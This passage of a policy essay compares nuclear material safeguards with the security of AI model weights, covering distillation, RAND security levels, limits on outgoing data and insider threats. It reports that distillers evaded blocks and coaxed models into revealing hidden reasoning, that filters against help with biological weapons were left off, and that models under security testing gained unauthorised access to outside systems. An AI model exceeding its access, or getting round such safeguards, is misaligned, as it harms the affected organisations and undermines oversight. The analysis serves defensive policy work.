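Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this growth makes guarding unworkable as a permanent strategy. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, her response to Hendrycks and colleagues, shares their worry about terrorists and doesn't object in principle to protecting chips and weights. She opposes the goal of keeping a dangerous ability out of reach indefinitely.

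She distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the best systems are at a given time. A government might care about it to know how fast AI is advancing or how many countries can compete. Controls on large clusters suit this purpose because the best systems always need the largest clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and the cost of reaching it falls over time. Terrorism is a problem of the second kind, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack.

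Toner illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors would watch large stocks and enrichment plants, much as they do now. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to investigate anyone who owned a large plot of land. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner argues that AI is. She writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

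The threshold falls as better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Anson Ho's best guess is that developers need about a tenth as much compute each year, a personal view he gives in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His 80 percent range for the yearly reduction is twofold to fiftyfold.

Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained on 100,000 chips. If the compute needed for that skill falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a training run of the same length on the same kind of chip needs 100,000 / *r*^*t* chips.

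| Years after the skill first appears | Chips needed if *r* = 2 | Chips needed if *r* = 10 | Chips needed if *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 100 | under 1 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 10 | under 1 |

At Ho's central estimate, eight chips in a basement would be enough after about four years. The range runs from less than two and a half years to between thirteen and fourteen. The price falls even faster, because chips also improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Combined with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of a fixed capability about fifteenfold a year, so a training run that costs $300 million today would cost around $90,000 in three years.

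Ho admits that the evidence behind such projections is poor. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mostly because few developers reveal how much compute they used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a slower rate of two- to sixfold, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Barnett's institute, MIRI, argues for a much higher one. Ho also applies a common-sense check. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to explain such a gain.

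Better training data probably accounts for part of the gap, and the growth of training runs may account for another part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. The first was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

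If this is right, someone with eight chips would gain much less from recent progress than a company with 8,000, and the bottom rows of the table are too pessimistic. But the paper is not strong evidence either, because its experiments were very small and it extends their results to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

The upper rows matter more, because a terrorist group is unlikely to train its own model when it can wait for someone else to do so. Only a handful of companies can assemble 100,000 chips, but many companies, governments and even some universities could find 1,000. Any one of them can publish the weights, and then everybody has them. The falling threshold is therefore dangerous mainly because it increases the number of organisations that hold the weights, long before a terrorist group could train a model itself. By contrast, the number of organisations able to make HEU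 has never grown tenfold in a year.

### Guarding the know-how

Compute requirements fall because researchers discover better methods, so keeping those methods secret might slow the fall. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied for RAND what this would take. They define an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system. Twenty experts in security and AI helped them identify 44 ways an insight could leak.

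A developer can keep its weights on a few protected servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop, which removes a whole class of attacks. It can't confine an insight this way, because researchers need it for their work and it ends up in their code, documents, messages and memories. An insight may also be very small. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the field's most important ideas, such as the transformer's attention mechanism, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from how a product behaves, even if nothing leaks.

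RAND's main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know everything. Against the most capable governments, this would require isolated buildings, limits on travel, no work from home and perhaps living quarters on site. No researcher could belong to two of the most sensitive projects, although progress in AI often comes from combining ideas. The experts generally agreed that such measures would be necessary against those governments and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

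Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, had on-site housing and censored mail, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the plutonium bomb's design to Moscow. The design was useful to the Soviet Union only because it could build reactors and make plutonium. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen training method helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. A finished model, by contrast, is immediately useful to whoever holds the weights.

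Know-how is therefore a poor input to guard if the aim is to stop terrorists, though a company or a state may have good reason to protect it from rivals. The exception is insights into how to improve a model after its main training, or how to get more out of it in use. These are often cheap to apply, and RAND warns that they could let a small team, or even one person, strengthen a model that anyone can download.

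Secrecy would also fail if others made the same discovery independently. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which worked through a problem at length before answering, several competitors produced their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, suggests that merely knowing something is possible may encourage others to work on reproducing it.

### Taking the ability and leaving the weights

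A competitor can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It sends the stronger model a large number of questions, usually through the paid connection that businesses use to build products on it, and records the answers. It adjusts the weights of its own model until that model gives similar answers. The two sets of weights are different and may not even be the same size, but much of the ability has passed from one model to the other. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Most companies forbid customers to use their products to train a competing model.

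On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that six firms based in China were doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since late 2024 against four American model families, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Moonshot had allegedly collected millions of exchanges, and Z.AI billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process and produce.

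According to the agencies, the firms hid their activity by opening fraudulent accounts and sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. When an American company blocked one route, the firms' systems automatically switched to another. In some prompts, they asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which could reveal steps the developer had meant to hide.

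The advisory described the Chinese state's role only as "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the firms answered The Next Web's request for comment. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to this use of it.

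They probably overstated the case when they also called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Epoch AI reviews the patchy evidence and guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold. Smaller distilled models also tend to be less capable. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the score on a hard mathematics competition fell from 79.8 percent for R1 to 72.6 percent for a large distilled model and 28.9 percent for the smallest. The Chinese firms still need to do a lot of trial-and-error training of their own, and MiniMax and Z.AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

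The savings are much larger for a narrow skill, sometimes a hundredfold or more on a single mathematics test. That matters for misuse because an attacker needs only one dangerous skill. A developer can partly defend against this by training its model to refuse dangerous questions and closing the accounts of people who keep asking them, which makes the answers a student model would need hard to collect.

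Distillation has no counterpart in the nuclear case. A spy who learns how a bomb works still needs the enriched uranium, but a developer can get a working substitute for a model by training another on its outputs. The original weights never leave their server, so even perfect protection against theft would not prevent this. To prevent it, a company has to monitor its customers or stop selling access to the model, and those sales pay for its research.

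The six firms have shown no interest in terrorism. But several of them publish their models' weights, so an ability they extract from a guarded American model may end up in a file that anyone can download.

### Guarding the DNA instead

Given these problems, it may be easier to guard something that the attacker needs outside the AI system. Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to specification. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order fragments. Before shipping an order, a supplier can screen it by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. President Biden's executive order on AI promoted such screening. Toner includes it in a rough list of possible defences, but says she is no expert in biosecurity.

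The great advantage of screening is that it applies equally to customers who used a stolen model, a free one or their own knowledge of virology. It also gets no weaker as models become cheaper to train.

Synthetic DNA is still harder to control than uranium. Commercial firms in many countries sell it, and a buyer can look for one that doesn't screen orders. Laboratories can also buy machines to make their own. Some pathogens occur in nature, so an attacker might not need synthetic DNA, and screening against a list of known threats may miss a new one. A virus also multiplies once it infects living cells, so one successful order could be enough, just as one stolen copy of a model's weights is. Most importantly, screening protects against only one kind of attack. Someone who uses AI to break into a power company's network needs a computer and an internet connection, and no government can make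 those scarce.

### What an expensive frontier still buys

While old capabilities become cheaper, the newest ones become more expensive, which favours guarding. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training about 3.5-fold. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. A dangerous skill that requires a model at this level will therefore appear first at very few companies, and their weights will be scarce for a while.

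Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully catch up through cleverness. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Smaller rivals can invent better methods, but so can the leaders, who can afford more experiments and higher salaries. They can also copy published ideas, but each attempt takes a new training run of perhaps three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Of these approaches, only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders, and Ho expects it to narrow the gap without closing it.

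These figures allow a rough estimate of how long good security can delay a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Ho guesses that the gap in compute has not changed much, so I assume that the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year. If its methods improve tenfold a year as well, its effective compute grows fiftyfold. It then needs log 10 / log 50 = 0.59 years, or about seven months, to match what the leader can do today. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a further factor of three, the delay falls to just under four months. Across Ho's range for the yearly improvement in methods, the delay with distillation is between about two and a half and six months.

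The central figure is close to the four-month average lag that Epoch AI has measured since January 2026 for the best open-weight models. The match is partly luck, because the factor of three is a guess and Ho's tenfold estimate may already include some of the benefit of training on other models' outputs. But both figures suggest that once a company sells access to a frontier model, guarding its weights keeps comparable abilities from everyone else for months rather than decades.

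A delay of months can help a lot if defenders use the time. Toner herself supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time in which society can prepare for it. She also thinks chip export controls are a reasonable way to limit how many players can build world-class clusters, though they are useless against eight GPUs in a basement.

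The delay could be longer for a model that its developer uses only internally. Rivals cannot query the model to distil it, so they have to match its abilities through their own research and chips. A thief who copies the weights gets those abilities overnight, without doing that work.

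## Locking up the material and the weights

Whoever guards uranium or a file of weights first has to decide which thieves to plan for. A lock that stops a curious employee won't stop a team with explosives, and nobody can prepare for every conceivable attack. Nuclear regulators therefore use a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. It covers their number, weapons, tools and training, and whether they have inside help. Engineers then design the fences, vaults and guard force to stop those attackers, and inspectors can test whether they would.

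Soviet planners had in effect chosen the foreign spy as their design basis threat. After 1991, a technician with a key was a more likely thief. Each country still defines its own design basis threat, and some plan for much weaker threats than others do. Bunn has argued that every country should at least protect against a small group of well-armed and well-trained outsiders, one well-placed insider, or both working together.

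A break-in in South Africa suggests that it is not excessive to prepare for more than one group and more than one point of entry. In November 2007 two armed teams entered from different sides of the Pelindaba nuclear site, which held hundreds of kilograms of HEU. One got past an electrified fence, shot a man in the emergency control centre and spent about 45 minutes inside the perimeter. Neither team reached the uranium, and the police never publicly established what the attackers had come for.

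### Two rounds of work in Russia

American and Russian teams usually secured a building in two rounds. The first round was cheap repairs that took weeks or months. Workers bricked up ground-floor windows, hung steel doors with proper locks, and put radiation detectors at the exits. In some storage areas they covered the containers with concrete blocks that could only be moved with lifting equipment. The second round took much longer and added sensors on the fences and walls, cameras, a central alarm station, hardened vaults, and computerised records to replace the paper ledgers.

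Doing the repairs first made sense because many of the early thieves were opportunists. A steel door might have stopped the naval officer who broke a padlock on a shed in 1993, but stopping a prepared gang also required alarms and guards who responded to them.

Progress was slow until 2005, when Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work and aimed to finish most of it by the end of 2008. They came close, and by late 2009 American-funded upgrades were complete at about 210 of an estimated 250 buildings with weapons-usable material in the former Soviet Union, most of them in Russia. The estimated total had fallen from more than 400 a decade earlier, so the percentage completed depends on which estimate one uses. Some of the remaining buildings were at plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, and Russia would not let Americans into them.

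The word "secured" can also mislead. In 2007, US congressional auditors found that the Energy Department was counting buildings as secure after the first round alone, even where it still planned the second.

Keeping the equipment working proved harder to fund and to measure than installing it. American visitors to Russian sites with upgraded security found a security door that staff had propped open for convenience, and guards who patrolled without ammunition. Rich countries have the same problem. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that stores much of America's HEU. They set off alarms, but the guards were used to false ones, and a camera that could have shown the intruders had been broken for months.

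### Buying time for the guards

Any wall can be breached eventually, so walls are built to delay a thief until the guards arrive. Suppose the guards need ten minutes to reach a vault, and a thief needs one minute to get through the fence, two for the outer door and twelve for the vault. If a sensor at the fence raises the alarm as the thief starts to cut, the guards arrive five minutes before the vault opens. If that sensor is broken and the first working one is on the vault door, they arrive two minutes before it opens. If the only working sensor is inside the vault, they arrive too late. A thicker fence would not help in this last case, because the guards would still not be alerted until the thief was inside the vault.

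Engineers place several barriers and sensors one behind another, an approach called layered defence or defence in depth. If each of three sensors misses one intruder in ten, and their failures are independent, all three should miss only one in a thousand. The failures were not independent at the Russian sites that lost power in 1998, where the alarms, cameras and radiation detectors all stopped at the same moment.

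Full protection of this kind is expensive, so the rules require it only where a theft would matter most, an approach called graded protection. Guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency reserve the strictest category for sites with at least two kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing at least five kilograms of U-235. Spent reactor fuel can be guarded less heavily because its radiation would injure a thief.

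### Insiders

Fences and guards do little against someone whose job is to handle the material. In nearly every known theft of HEU or plutonium where investigators have established what happened, the thief was an insider or had an insider's help. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium from it. He knew that the plant wrote off a few percent of its uranium as normal waste, so he took a little at a time over several months and stayed within that margin. The police caught him by chance while arresting acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

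Known thefts probably make insiders look less common than they are, because a careful insider may leave no sign of the theft, while an outsider leaves evidence such as a hole in a fence.

The main remedy is the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with the material and each person must be able to recognise what the other is doing. If one worker in a thousand were willing to steal, and managers paired people at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. The real benefit is smaller, because a thief can recruit or bribe a partner, and the second person may stop watching after a few uneventful years.

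AI developers have copied the two-person rule. Anthropic was already introducing two-party controls when it set out its early proposals for securing frontier models, and it now requires a second person to authorise access to the weights. A computer can enforce this more strictly than a plant manager can, because it can keep the weights locked until the second person approves, but it can't make that person read the request first.

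Leaks of AI weights so far resemble past losses of nuclear material. RAND (2024) counts one clear leak of a leading model that nobody could reverse, and possibly a second. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online. In the other case, a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak began with a break-in at the developer.

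### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's framework does for weights roughly what a design basis threat does for uranium. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 routes by which an attacker might steal a model's weights. They kept a route if they found a real case of its use, or if several experts vouched for a case that was not public. They also kept a few routes that most experts considered new but likely.

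The routes fall into nine categories. Four are forms of ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, undermining the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy. A fifth covers eavesdropping and ways into isolated networks. The next three are physical entry, which ranges from a planted device to a military takeover; attacks through suppliers; and bribing, extorting or planting staff. The last covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation.

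RAND had already sorted attackers into five classes, and the experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was for each class to use each route against an average technology company. Eight routes were feasible only for capable governments. That leaves as many as thirty that a criminal gang or a determined employee might manage. A company that blocks every route in one category is still exposed to the others.

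Experts agreed fairly well in their ratings of amateurs and criminals, but much less in their ratings of governments, whose best operations rarely become public. For that reason, RAND thinks its list probably understates the danger.

Each security level describes what a developer needs to withstand one class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
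|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Access controls and logs, multi-factor logins, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit, monitoring of copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, narrow interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
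| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, a delay for review |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection beyond what any company could achieve in 2024 |

SL2 is mainly meant to leave no blind spots in ordinary security. RAND also considers it critical to move all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level. SL3 addresses this risk partly by giving fewer people access to the weights.

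A researcher who wants to test or adjust a model rarely needs the file containing its weights. A small, simple program can pass the request to the model and return the result, much as a bank teller fetches money without letting the customer into the vault.

A uranium store can stay shut for years, but a company earns money from a model only while the model is answering requests from the internet. So the weights have to be in use on many machines at once, and each machine needs a connection to send answers out.

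### Limiting what can leave

The weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte or more, while its answers are short pieces of text. A limit on outgoing data can therefore let the answers through and still make the weights very slow to steal.

A terabyte is 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits (10^10 bits) a second, it leaves in

8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds

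or about 13 minutes. Over a connection with a limit of 1 megabit (10^6 bits) a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

The tightest limit in the table, 1 megabit a second, still leaves room for useful work. At about four bytes per token, it allows some 30,000 tokens a second, enough for hundreds of replies at once. But a large company needs far more. If its models write a trillion tokens a day, they send out four terabytes of text, so a terabyte of weights is only as big as six hours of normal traffic. One limit for the whole company would be too loose to help much, so each group of machines needs its own. Because these limits add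 up, ten groups limited to 1 megabit a second each can together let a terabyte out in nine days, which is another reason to run the most dangerous model in few places.

As with the vault, the delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. Ninety-three days is probably long enough to catch a criminal gang, but it may not be enough for the best state hackers, since RAND reports that most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a compulsory delay for the company to review sensitive interactions before they go ahead. It also wants the limit built into hardware, because an attacker who controls a computer can change a limit set only in its software.

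Network limits don't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. Developers still need guards and searches for unauthorised devices, much as a uranium plant does, but a drive, unlike uranium, gives off no radiation that a detector at the door could pick up.

Anthropic adopted what it called preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, when it introduced its stricter ASL-3 security standard. The limits were among more than 100 controls, most of them familiar from other security-conscious organisations.

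### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other governments. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes (2026) reports the same rating in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, but Mehta (2026) puts both companies below SL3 in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

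Most of the coverage concerned China, but the phrase "just below" SL3 is more troubling for anyone worried about terrorists. A company at SL3 can probably keep out a crime syndicate or a well-funded terrorist group, but one slightly below it has a security gap that such a group might find. Two anonymous descriptions are not enough to judge how large that gap is.

Anthropic's own account of its security is more favourable on this point. Anthropic says the ASL-3 measures protect the weights against attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to what SL3 requires, but it makes no such claim about governments. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the appendix on weights in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic plans for criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and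 state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, and states that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of stopping them. Anthropic and the reviewers therefore agree about governments, and any disagreement is about criminals, terrorists and ordinary employees.

Excluding sophisticated insiders is a serious limitation, since insiders were often behind the nuclear thefts. It is also hard to avoid, because Anthropic runs its models largely in other companies' data centres, where a technician may have physical access to machines that hold the weights without having passed Anthropic's vetting. The appendix describes new computing capacity at providers with uneven security as a growing problem.

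The appendix lists ten controls. For example, some computers run only approved programs, and staff with special privileges on the cloud systems have to prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. That may be sensible, since the caveats could help a thief, but outsiders cannot tell how complete the protection is without them.

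One incident from the same report suggests that separating use of a model from access to its weights is worthwhile. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could query the models but did not get the weights.

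A safeguard at Anthropic was out of order for longer than the camera at Y-12. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A later review of stored conversations found no sign of worrying misuse. These filters do not protect weights, but anyone who relies on a list of security controls should ask how long one of them could be out of order before somebody noticed.

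Anthropic's published goals include "moonshot" research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy. Anthropic expressly declines to make these goals hard commitments.

### Is protection against states worth attempting?

Hendrycks and colleagues would not worry much about a company that stops at SL3, if it actually reaches that level, because SL3 protects against the terrorists and leaking employees they are concerned about. They think security against superpowers is implausible, and their plan needs it less because the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is credible only if each side can get into the other's systems.

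The scale of state hacking supports their pessimism. RAND cites American plans to spend at least $3.7 billion on military cyber operations in 2020, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND also judged in 2024 that a company could not yet reach SL5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. An AI company that spent heavily on trying, and slowed its research as a result, might still have its weights stolen.

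Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, rejects this fatalism and thinks developers should try to secure their models against states as well. RAND's scale gives one good reason to agree with him. Hendrycks and colleagues have a case against aiming at SL5, but SL4, the level below, is meant to stop most of the standard operations that leading state hackers can mount more than a hundred times a year, though not the rare one to which a superpower gives top priority. A company that makes theft hard enough that a government can attempt it only occasionally has achieved something, even though the best attackers may still succeed.

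State attackers also differ widely. By one estimate that RAND quotes, North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and its hackers are known for stealing money. A government like that might sell a stolen model or use it for extortion. The threat of retaliation, which supposedly restrains a superpower, is less likely to restrain such a government.

Even a cautious government could lose its stolen copy of the weights. In 2016 and 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, one of the best-protected organisations in the world. Within weeks of the main release, attackers whom the American government later identified as North Korean had built one of the tools into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

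Weights in the hands of several governments would carry the same risk. Suppose that five governments had each stolen a copy, and that each had a 5 percent chance per year of letting it leak. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk grows with the number of copies. The chance of at least one leak within a year would be

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23

or 23 percent. A company that had planned only for terrorists could then see its model reach terrorists anyway, by way of an attacker it had decided not to plan for.

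How much this matters depends on how soon others could match the model without stealing it. If comparable open-weight models appear after about four months, as they recently have for models on public sale, the chance of a leak in that time is only about 8 percent on the same assumptions, and a later leak would give others little they couldn't already get. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, or the model has a dangerous skill that others are slow to match, stolen copies stay valuable for longer and the case for SL4 is much stronger. Graded protection would concentrate spending on those models and spare companies the expense of guarding every model as if it were the most dangerous.

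SL3 may also become too weak to stop the attackers it was meant for. RAND sorted attackers by what they could do in 2024, and AI models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A criminal group with a good model may soon be able to carry out operations that once required a government. In the August appendix, Anthropic expects attackers' abilities to grow faster than defences mature. It also says that weights become more tempting to steal as companies close the easier ways to extract a model's abilities. A developer that wants to keep its weights from terrorists may therefore have to adopt measures that RAND designed against states.

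A design basis threat for AI weights should treat the model itself as a possible insider, a threat that nuclear planners never faced from fissile material. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models undergoing security tests had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts.

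## Counting material, copies and chips

Even good locks sometimes fail, and an owner who doesn't know something is missing can't look for it or warn anyone. Nuclear plants try to detect losses through material accounting, which means measuring and recording their material so that a loss shows up as a discrepancy. A shopkeeper does much the same when he compares his stock with his invoices and receipts.

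### The material balance

A plant first draws a boundary around an area, such as a workshop or a store, and measures everything that crosses it. At intervals, often once a year, staff also measure everything inside. The gap between the books and the measured stock is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the formula:

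MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 990. According to its books it should have 410 kilograms left. If staff find only 402, then

MUF = (400 + 1,000 − 990) − 402 = 8 kg

To judge whether a gap matters, the agency uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of U-235 for HEU. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so the finished bomb may contain less. For uranium below 20 percent enrichment, the amount rises to 75 kilograms of U-235, because someone would still have to enrich it. The worker who stole from the Luch plant in 1992 took about a twentieth of a significant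 quantity.

The agency also has to detect a loss quickly. It estimates in its glossary that a state with every workshop ready could turn HEU or plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and pure compounds such as oxides in one to three weeks. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month, which might be too late to stop such a state. A terrorist group would probably need much longer to make the parts.

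### An error larger than a bomb

Some plants keep all their material in separate items, such as sealed fuel rods. Staff can count these, so the MUF should be zero, and any other result means a mistake or a missing item. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to account for, because staff have to weigh and sample them and no measurement is exact. The agency's glossary lists expected errors of 0.2 percent for a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, 4 percent for stores of scrap and 25 percent for stores of waste.

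At a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. This figure is a standard deviation, so even without any theft, the books would be wrong by more than 10 kilograms in about one year out of three, and the 8-kilogram gap in the example above would not be unusual.

The plant's managers could still decide to investigate any gap above a certain size. If they accept one false alarm in twenty years, they have to set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16.5 kilograms. A thief who took exactly that much would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing, the plant would have to lose twice as much:

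3.29 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 32.9 kg

That is about four significant quantities. A thief who took 8 kilograms would have only about a one-in-five chance of setting off the alarm.

Real plants can be much larger. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes how Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to Japan's Rokkasho plant while it was still being planned. Miller found that, with one stocktaking a year, inspectors could be confident of detecting a loss only if it exceeded 246 kilograms, or more than thirty significant quantities. The IAEA once used this kind of calculation to set a realistic target for its inspectors, but dropped the target from its revised criteria in 1991. Lyman suggests that dropping it may have served to conceal how little the method could detect.

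Counting more often helps, because less material passes through the plant between counts. With monthly counts, the plant in the example could reliably detect a loss of just under 3 kilograms within the month, though at Rokkasho's scale the figure would still be about 20 kilograms. But a full count interrupts production, and a patient thief could take a little each month. A badly calibrated instrument would also be wrong in the same direction every time, so its errors would add up over the year instead of cancelling out.

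Lyman's cases suggest that plants often account for their material less accurately than theory predicts. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the plant could not account for about 69 kilograms. Its instruments for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment, inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough to make a bomb. The IAEA wanted the plant's operator to cut open the sealed work boxes and measure the powder directly, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the missing plutonium public. It then took two years and $100 million to reduce the unexplained amount to less than 10 kilograms.

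A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant had been leaking for months when, in February 2005, the company that ran the plant described its accounting system as "the most advanced in the world". By the time the company found the leak, liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium had escaped. The accounting staff took eight months to notice an anomaly, but they still noticed before the safety staff, several of whose instruments were not working.

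Accounting records can fail to show the loss of enough material for a bomb, so plants also need seals, cameras and guards. An intact seal gives an inspector good reason to think that nobody has opened the container since the last measurement. Cameras help expose tricks that would make a false count look right. The agency's glossary lists several, including borrowing material from another plant for an inspection and replacing real fuel with dummies.

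These inspections are mainly meant to catch governments that divert their own material, while each country's own accounting system is meant to detect theft. But Lyman argues that the two purposes overlap, because records good enough to expose a plant operator who diverts material would also help an honest operator catch employees who steal it.

### Thefts that nobody missed

According to Bunn, in virtually all the known thefts of HEU or plutonium, nobody noticed that the material was missing until it was seized. One would expect seizures to dominate the record, since police seizures are how most nuclear thefts become known, but the record would also include thefts that accountants discovered, and there are hardly any. Many of the known thefts were from former Soviet plants with terrible accounting records, so they are weaker evidence about a modern plant with good instruments.

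The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. It contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, and 359 of them, nearly 8 percent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Countries reported 147 incidents in 2024. The IAEA (2025) classed three of these as likely trafficking or malicious use and had too little information to judge another 21.

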